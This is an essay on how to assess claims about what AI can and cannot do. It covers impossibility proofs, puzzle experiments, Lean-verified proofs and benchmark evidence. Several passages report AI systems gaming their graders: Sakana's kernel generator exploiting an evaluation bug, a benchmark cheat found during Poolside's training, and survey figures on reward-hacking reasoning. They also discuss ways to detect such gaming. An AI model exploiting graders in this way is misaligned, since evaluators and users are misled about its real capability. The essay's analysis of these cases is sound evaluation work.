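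The organizations behind Lean and its library certified the proof within about a day. The long record of failed proofs was a good reason to doubt Alpöge's announcement, but it hardly mattered once the proof had passed a test that a false proof would be very unlikely to pass. The test also took modest computing resources. Compiling the code took about 100 gigabytes of memory, and one of the checking programs needed only 3 minutes and 15 seconds, so it made sense to run the test even on a kind of claim that had almost always been wrong.

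## Arguments that AI cannot do something

A patent examiner can reject an overbalanced wheel without building it because it would violate the conservation of energy. A comparable law for AI would let people dismiss some capability claims without running the system. Researchers have proposed several candidates, including a proof about learning, two theorems from mathematics and computer science, and a series of experiments with puzzles.

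### Learning human intelligence from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers the most ambitious argument, a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the computing time it needs grows so quickly with its size that no computer could solve large cases. The paper concludes that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

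In their proof, an engineer can freely sample examples of situations and of how people behaved in them. She has to find a program, no longer than a set length, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The proof links her task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, a source produces questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to say which. If the engineer had a method that could learn from any source of examples, she could run it on this one and check whether the resulting program did noticeably better than a coin toss. This would solve an intractable problem, so no practical method of that kind can exist.

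Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the engineer only needs a method that learns from human behaviour, not one that learns from any source. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Some sources are probably unlearnable, such as one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic hash function, which is designed so that nobody can work backwards from the result. But nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles such a source.

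Guerzhoy exposed the gap in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels on the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. Every step still applies. The proof would then show that computers cannot learn to classify those photographs, but they have classified them well since 2012. It would also show that computers cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Guerzhoy acknowledges that he did not prove machines can learn human-level intelligence. A repaired proof that this is intractable would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and would have to account for some network designs suiting some kinds of data much better than others. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that complexity results describe how computing time grows, and that a small advantage in intelligence can matter a lot in practice even if further gains take much more computation.

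The argument also assumes that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) points out that if people are purely physical, a physical process on Earth has already produced human intelligence. If producing it is intractable, then either P = NP or something extraordinarily unlikely happened here. This is a good reply to the claim that no physical process could produce human intelligence in a reasonable time. But evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, so the reply does not show that training a network on text would be practical.

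### Training on a model's own output

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, looks more like a conservation law. It states that processing data cannot add information about whatever produced the data. Suppose a photograph of a car is so blurred that a 3 and an 8 on the number plate would look identical. AI software can draw a sharp 8, but it is guessing, because the photograph does not show which of the two digits was on the plate.

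Some people infer that an AI system cannot improve by training on its own output. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, set out when this is true. Let X be the subject the model is meant to learn, D the training data and Z the trained model. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures, in bits, how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. The information that D and Z together give about X can be split in two ways:

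I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The term I(X;Z|D) is the information about X that the model would add for someone who already has the data. If the model learned about X only from the data, this term is zero. In that case, I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;D), because I(X;D|Z) cannot be negative.

If a model writes text and its successor trains only on that text, the successor can have no more information about X than the first model had. In practice it usually has less, because a finite sample leaves out rare cases. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they repeatedly trained a model that judges answers on its own verdicts, keeping the answers the same. Its verdicts became harsher each time until it rejected nearly everything. However, the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that models collapse when synthetic text replaces the original data but remain stable when it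 is added.

When something outside the model checks its output, the limit on the new model's information about X rises to I(X;D) + I(X;S|D), where S is the result of the check and the second term is what the check reveals about X beyond the data. The check could be a laboratory experiment, a set of software tests or a judge that stays fixed while the model changes. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model invented programming problems and tried to solve them, while a separate program ran the code to see whether it worked. The model's reasoning improved without any training examples written by people. Such a system breaks no law because it has an outside source of information, just as James Cox's clock drew its energy from changes in air pressure.

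Search can also produce knowledge that the inequality seems to rule out. The number 8,051 already determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so finding them adds no information in Shannon's sense, which the inequality uses. But most people don't know the factors until they calculate them. The inequality describes an ideal observer with unlimited computing power, for whom a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing to the axioms. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and argues that computation can create this kind of information.

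Sceptics have narrowed their claim accordingly. In the subtitle of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) warn that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". They mean building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models, and they accept that a neural network could do this. They also write that leading developers have already begun to build it into their systems. The remaining claim, that a model cannot improve merely by imitating itself, is true but rules out little of what developers are trying to do.

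Zenil and colleagues argue that because AI systems can now produce proposals very easily, progress depends on sorting the good ones from the bad. A compiler or a proof checker does this well, but no equally reliable check exists for a legal strategy or a theory of history. A poor check can also do harm, because a model may learn to exploit the check's faults instead of doing the task.

### Checking every program for safety

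Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever launch a missile. For any program P that has no access to missiles, a programmer could write a new program that runs P and then launches one. The new program would launch a missile only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. If there were such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would finish, and then did the opposite.

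*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to alignment, the property of behaving as people intend. It follows that no tool can correctly sort every possible AI system into aligned and unaligned. However, the theorem does not rule out proving that a particular system has a property. For example, anyone who reads a one-line program that prints "hello" can verify that it will never launch a missile.

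Developers can also restrict themselves to designs that are easier to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts Rice's theorem and concludes that safety should be built into a system's architecture, including a guarantee that the system eventually stops. Properties of the code itself remain decidable, and some of them guarantee good behaviour. For example, a program with no means of opening a network connection cannot send email.

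A checker can also be allowed to answer "don't know", approving a system only when it has a proof and refusing all others. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* counts it as a failure that such a checker must refuse some safe systems. A cautious regulator might accept those refusals to avoid ever approving an unsafe system. The developer could supply the proof, as Alpöge did for the Riemann hypothesis, so that the checker would only have to verify it.

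Rice's theorem does not apply to a real computer with a fixed amount of memory and a limit on its running time. In principle, someone could test such a system on every possible input, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard even for feed-forward networks, in which data flows in only one direction, so no fast method works for all such networks unless P = NP. Like the argument about learning, this result concerns the worst case, and the paper accepts that narrower problems may be solvable.

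The lack of a precise definition is probably a more serious obstacle than any of these theorems. A mathematician can define exactly what it means for a program never to open a network connection, but nobody has defined as precisely what it means for a chatbot never to give harmful advice, so there is no exact claim to prove.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Other "cannot" claims come from experiments. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. It used four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

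Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight. Near that point, the models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues thought these results suggested a fundamental limit on the reasoning of such models.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, appeared within days and pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can never all get across, as *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) later confirmed. Apple's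 team had scored attempts at these puzzles as failures, although solving them was as impossible as building an overbalanced wheel that turns forever.

Lawsen also objected that long answers exceeded the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, the 32,767 moves for 15 disks would take roughly 328,000 tokens, five times the limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials.

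The token limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, which need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short. Apple's revised paper leaves out the impossible crossings but still reports failures on a crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong by the fourth move.

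*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, found that each side was partly right. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only river-crossing puzzles that had solutions. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs in a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves are safe. The team also asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that its length was no longer a problem, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks.

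By November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a language model for one move at a time and sampled several answers for each move, accepting an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the vote picks the correct move with probability

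1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model gets 99 per cent of moves right. Without voting, it would almost certainly make a mistake within the first thousand moves. With voting, it has about a 34 per cent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error if k = 3, and about a 99 per cent chance if k = 4. This calculation assumes that the samples are independent. The model also relied on the voting and on people having already decided how to divide up the task, so the achievement belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone.

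The same distinction appears in work from 2026. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. Models working alone found the next term less often as the number of existing terms increased, and eventually they almost never found it. The researchers supplied the correct earlier terms, so earlier mistakes could not have caused this collapse. It did not occur when the models could write and run code. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports sharp collapses on nine puzzles. However, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at stacking blocks, a version of another of Apple's four puzzles.

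A claim that AI cannot do something needs to state its conditions, just as a claim that it can does. Apple's experiment supported the conclusion that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cannot list the moves for ten disks in a single answer. It did not support the broader claim that reasoning models cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi, because writing a ten-line program that generates the moves also solves the puzzle.

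### Predictions about the limits of AI

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts sceptical arguments about language models by why a task is supposedly beyond them. The task might be impossible for any computer, too slow to compute, impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data, too complex for the network to represent, or not computation at all. He finds that surprisingly many of the arguments are really about learning from data, and people can often test those by training a larger model.

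| Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace (1843): the Analytical Engine cannot originate anything | A mathematician used Claude to produce a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1969): single-layer perceptrons cannot compute certain functions | Still true, but networks with more layers can |
| Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020): completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond any pure language model | GPT-3 could do simple sums the same year |
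| Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues (2022): large language models "still can't plan" | Gemini 3.0 Pro solves block-stacking problems |
| Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2022): systems more powerful than humans are impossible | Wrong for some mathematics, undecided for intelligence in general |

Lovelace was writing about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Guerzhoy notes that this design is equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. With enough memory and time, it could in principle run Claude. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, from a book announced in University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), is harder to judge because "more powerful" could mean many things.

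The prediction about perceptrons lasted because it came with a proof about a precisely defined machine. A single-layer perceptron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose it must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each weight must then exceed t, because either input alone must produce a 1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0, which must not exceed t, so t cannot be negative. The two weights together exceed 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Adding a layer removes the problem, so the proof never applied to neural networks in general.

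These five predictions are not a random sample, and people remember bold mistakes better than cautious forecasts that came true. Optimists have been wrong too. In 1950 Turing predicted that a machine would be able to pass for human in conversation by about 2000, which was too early. The sceptics' record is a reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility, but not evidence that any particular AI product works.

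### The limits that hold

Some AI claims belong in Seymore's Type I, with perpetual motion. The claim that a tool can decide whether any program is safe contradicts Rice's theorem. The claim that a tool can recover the true digits from a picture that does not contain them contradicts the data-processing inequality. No AI system can solve the Tower of Hanoi with n disks in fewer than 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or solve the river-crossing puzzle with six pairs and a boat that holds three. An examiner could reject all of these claims without a test, if the claimant really means "any program" or "the true digits".

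Physics sets limits as well. The second law of thermodynamics implies that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A computer that tried every possible 256-bit encryption key, erasing one bit per key, would need more energy than the sun gives out in 10²² years. No improvement in AI can change that figure, but it applies only to trying every key. An AI system might find a weakness in the encryption method that makes most of the search unnecessary.

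Ordinary costs are a weaker kind of limit. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so if 20 disks cost $1,000 to solve move by move, 40 would cost about $1 billion. Almost no one could pay that today, but the price per move can fall, and a short program already describes the whole solution.

Type II, pseudoscience, would include a system whose only evidence of improvement is a score it gives itself and nobody else can reproduce. Li and colleagues' judge shows how such scores can drift while the work stays the same.

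Nearly everything else belongs in Type III, alongside regrown teeth, because it may yet prove possible. This includes learning human-level intelligence from data, improving through outside checks, completing very long tasks without error, and proving that a particular system will never do a particular harmful thing. No known law settles these claims in either direction, so anyone assessing one has to examine the evidence for the system in question.

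## Evidence for claims that an AI system can do something

A capability claim states that an AI system can do a specified task under specified conditions. Evaluating the evidence for one requires knowing exactly what the developer claims, who ran the test, what help the system had, whether it could have had access to the answers, how many attempts it made, and whether other people can repeat the result. Well-known companies have gone wrong on each of these points, sometimes without anyone being dishonest.

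### Old solutions announced as new

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, lists them online and marks a problem as open when he does not know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, announced in a post that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened, because GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted his post.

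The search was still useful, because Bloom knows the subject well and had missed those papers. The word "found" was misleading because the system had located the papers but had not come up with the proofs itself. Micklewright cleared up a similar ambiguity in Ahmad's patent application by asking him what he meant by "perpetual motion", and a message to Bloom before the announcement would have cleared up this one.

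Even careful people can mistake an old result for a new one, and Lean, a proof-checking language, can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new. That same month, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon disproved the conjecture in Erdős problem 707 with a counterexample, and ChatGPT wrote a proof of it in Lean. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, lists this among the year's events as a "vibe-coded" proof, meaning that an AI model wrote the code from ordinary instructions. Alexeev and Mixon then discovered that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

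AI systems solved open Erdős problems within three months of Weil's mistake, so it would have been wrong to conclude from that mistake that they could not. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system built by Harmonic, proved the version of problem 124 on Bloom's list, which turned out to be easier than the one Erdős had intended. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle together solved problem 728.

By October 2026, OpenAI had released a batch of 722 mathematics papers. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard's post on the Xena blog, discusses them and sets out four questions about AI-generated proofs. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, so the error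 would be the reader's if they saw the word "Lean" and assumed it did.

A formal statement can also look right and be wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean statement that looks like this theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot the error at once. But an expert would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what the computer had proved when the company Axiom recently formalized another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups.

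### A grader with a hole in it

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced in February 2025 that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics chips. Based on its own tests, Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, a standard toolkit. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outsiders tried to verify the speed-ups and could not. The company then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had used it in a number of cases to bypass the check for correct answers. The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared this to marking one's own homework.

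Keely devised his hidden air tank deliberately, but Sakana's system exploited a flaw in its grader without anyone planning it. The system wrote many kernels and kept the ones that scored best. A kernel that skips the work runs faster than one that does it, so if the grader doesn't detect the skipped work, a search for high scores tends to find such kernels. The more thorough the search, the weaker a high score is as evidence of capability, unless someone has also checked the grader.

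Some of these cheats break a physical limit, and a tester can catch them with arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers in the usual way takes about 137 billion operations. A chip that can do 100 trillion operations a second needs at least 1.4 milliseconds to do this. If a kernel's measured time is a tenth of a millisecond, it has skipped some of the work. Catching cheats that stay within the limit requires other methods.

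Evaluators can keep some tests out of the system's reach. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of AI agents that write kernels and other programs, compares agents' results on tests they could use with their results on tests the researchers held back, across thousands of runs. An agent should improve on both sets if it has learned to write faster code, but only on the first if it has learned to fool the grader.

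Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a developer applying much the same reasoning to itself. Over one weekend, the score of a model in training jumped by 20 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming skill, to about 64 per cent, enough to top the public rankings. Its scores on other tests had not risen as well. Poolside's engineers suspected a cheat, found one and fixed it. Without that investigation, a company that wanted a good headline could have published the 64 per cent in good faith.

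These cheats have become more elaborate. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that in 72 per cent of such episodes the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit. Reading that reasoning is therefore worthwhile, but it would have revealed no such rationale in the other 28 per cent. NIST, which tested Newman's machine under its old name, now advises that scoring systems must resist gaming by the models they evaluate, which, unlike Newman's motor, can adapt to the test.

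### Workers behind the screen

The case of Orffyreus's maid has a modern parallel in which people allegedly did the work credited to AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. The app let customers buy from any online shop with one tap, and Saniger said that AI completed the purchases. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that the true rate of automation was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre filled in the forms by hand. Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted.

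Nate's investors asked questions. According to the charges, Saniger told them that people stepped in only for "edge cases", and he raised more than $40 million. The company had a dashboard showing the automation rate, but Saniger restricted access to it and called the figures a trade secret. Like the visitors to Keely's laboratory, the investors could see the output but had to take the claimant's word for what produced it.

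A buyer without access to the dashboard could have learned something from a load test. Suppose 300 contractors take three minutes over each order. If a tester places 1,000 orders at once, the contractors need four rounds and finish after about 12 minutes. Software can run all the orders together, so the thousandth should take little longer than the first. The test works better as a surprise, because a company that knows when it is coming can hire more people. Seeing the dashboard is still better evidence, and an investor being asked for millions can insist on it.

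A company could honestly sell a service in which AI completes most orders and people handle the rest, as long as it stated what share each handled.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

For about two years, developers advertised their models' programming skill with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code from before a bug was fixed, along with the bug report, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see.

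The original fixes are public, so a model's training data may include them. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination. A model that has memorized the fix will pass whether or not it could have worked the fix out. This raises the chance that a false claim passes and so lowers the likelihood ratio of a good score.

OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the bug report.

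Contamination and unfair tests make each other worse, even though the first raises scores and the second lowers them. A solver that has not seen the original fix has little chance of guessing the required function name, but a model that has seen it can reproduce the name from memory. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, were faulty, so much of any gain beyond the low 80s per cent may come from memory. A rise from 60 to 70 per cent is harder to dismiss, because most of the problems were sound.

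The word "Verified" referred to an earlier check, in which human programmers screened the problems for fairness but evidently missed many flaws. New questions fix the leak for a time, and secret ones fix it for longer, but outsiders cannot check secret questions for faults. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method before the test, as the Bureau of Standards did for Newman, and the questions after the test is retired.

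### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

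A company can raise its rating by chance alone if it submits many copies of a model and keeps only the highest score. Suppose it submits 27 identical copies, and luck in the votes gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the luckiest copy will score about 20 points above the model's true rating. A rival that submits one copy gains nothing on average, so it could have the better model and still rank lower.

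The site's operators disputed parts of the study and pointed out that their policy on testing unreleased models was public. They also argued, fairly, that a company ends up with a better product by picking the version people prefer. Some of Meta's 27 versions were presumably better than others. But the published rating then reflects both real improvement and luck, and a reader can't tell how much of each. An easy remedy is for the site to discard the old votes once the company has chosen its version, and have new voters rate it.

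The number of attempts matters for single tasks too. A system that succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. After one success, its developer can truthfully announce that it has done the task, but its usefulness depends on how hard it is to recognize a correct answer. The failed attempts waste only money if a computer can check the answers in seconds, but if a lawyer has to read all 50, the customer would do better to have the lawyer do the task.

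Low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones. A model may fail because testers put too little effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out its best performance. Apple's puzzle experiment showed that results can depend heavily on whether a model is allowed to write a program. A misleadingly low score is more serious when the ability being tested is dangerous.

### Results that carry their own proof

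All these questions are easier to answer when anyone can check the output. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, regardless of who found the factors, how many wrong numbers they tried first, or whether they saw the answer in a book. Four results from the second half of 2026 come close to being this easy to check.

| Result | How others can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK (July) | Experts, including HAWK's designers, can follow the attack | How often such searches succeed |
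| Faster 3SUM and shortest paths (October) | Specialists can read a simplified proof | Any practical gain in speed |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Anyone can run several independent proof checkers | Computing cost, the human share, an explanation |
| A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture (December) | A computer has checked the main theorems | The other cases, the human share |

The checks on the Riemann proof went further than any patent examiner's could. On the day of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) posted an itemized list in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, showing that all 175,187 files compiled and that a checker written independently of Lean's own had accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company that employs Alpöge. He used it only to run other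 people's programs, which anyone else could run too, so this connection doesn't weaken the checks as it would if he had asked Claude for its opinion of the proof.

A flaw in the proof checkers was a more realistic worry. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people briefly found a run of them in Lean's core and other proof checkers. Some Lean users feared a repeat of the Sakana problem, with an AI agent exploiting a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to, but he nevertheless wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that con-leche and a second checker of this kind both accepted Alpöge's proof. The checkers worked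 on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Lean's users had been preparing for claims like this. In a December 2025 discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025), one participant hoped that better tools would make it "easy to manage cranks", then wondered if that was naive. Another recalled a proposed blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, which members had immediately thought of many ways to cheat. The Paris Academy had a similar hope for Nicole's tables, which could be used to check proposed values of π. A proof checker can check a proof of almost any theorem, provided the author is willing to write it out in full.

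Google DeepMind's Cohen–Lenstra result, reported in Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), also relies on a computer check. The conjecture is a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from the rule that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. A team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case. That proof does not justify a claim to have proved the whole conjecture.

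*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) presents a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced and that Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. They published it as an ordinary paper for people to read. The proof concerns two standard problems: 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and APSP asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could do much better than about n² steps for the first and n³ for the second, and had built many other results on that assumption. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

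This overturned two important hypotheses, but programmers will not notice the speedup. Reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 divides the number of steps by n^0.0008. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 per cent of the running time, even if each step of the new method takes no longer than a step of the old one. Saving half would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The paper therefore justifies the claim "AI refutes the 3SUM hypothesis" but not "AI makes computers faster".

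The attack on HAWK had more practical consequences. HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it reduces the attacker's work to its square root. A key meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer could perform, could be broken in about 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded attacker might manage.

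PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) records that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No one was better placed to find a mistake in the attack, or had more reason to look for one. A concession from such people within a day is stronger evidence than any number of endorsements from the developer's friends. HAWK was not yet in use, so its designers lost their candidate but no customers were exposed.

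### Cost, credit and the next problem

A correct proof settles whether a theorem is true, but people usually want to know more about the system that produced it, starting with what it cost to run. The HAWK attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, so other organizations can judge whether they could afford something similar. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power he had used. Until he does, readers can't tell whether a university department could have got the same result.

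A proof checker also cannot show how much of a proof came from the human and how much from the AI. Alpöge is a professional number theorist who had hoped since his student days to work on the problem. By his own account, he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then outpaced him. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. This suggests that Claude's share was large, but the evidence is Alpöge's own recollection, and he works for the company that makes Claude. A better way to measure the human share would be to give the same system to several mathematicians of differing ability and to some non-mathematicians, and compare how far each group gets.

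Disputes about credit can become bitter, but they don't affect whether a proof is correct. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, certified in Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can "blow up", meaning they sometimes predict an infinite speed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied it.

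Alpöge's note also shows why it helps to check a claim without relying on the claimant's word. He wrote that an ordinary-prose version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke and put the true length at 60,000 pages. Mathematicians had run the code, so this made no difference to the theorem, but it would have been alarming if they had accepted the proof because they trusted him. It did remind them that no one can yet explain the argument from beginning to end.

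The hardest thing to infer from a famous success is how the system will do on the next problem, because developers announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they don't. At least one failure is on record. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but produced a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. That described the August result fairly but was a poor guide to what happened in November.

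*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's partial answer to the problem of selection. Earlier AI successes might have been on famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the great test decades in advance. A week before the proof, forecasters expected a solution around 2035. Success on a target chosen beforehand is much better evidence than success on one chosen afterwards, for the same reason that Laplace gave less weight to a witness's report that number 79 had been drawn if the witness had bet on that number. The Riemann hypothesis is still only one target, in a subject where computers can check the answers.

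OpenAI's 722 papers come closer to giving an error rate. Buzzard reports that the company has retracted three of them because of a sign error, all from the majority that came without Lean code. That is under 1 per cent of the roughly 400 papers in that group, but it counts only errors noticed in the first month.

### What a time horizon measures

To judge an AI system's general ability, people need its average performance over many tasks, not a list of its successes. METR, an independent evaluator, reports such an average in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model completes it with a 50% success rate.

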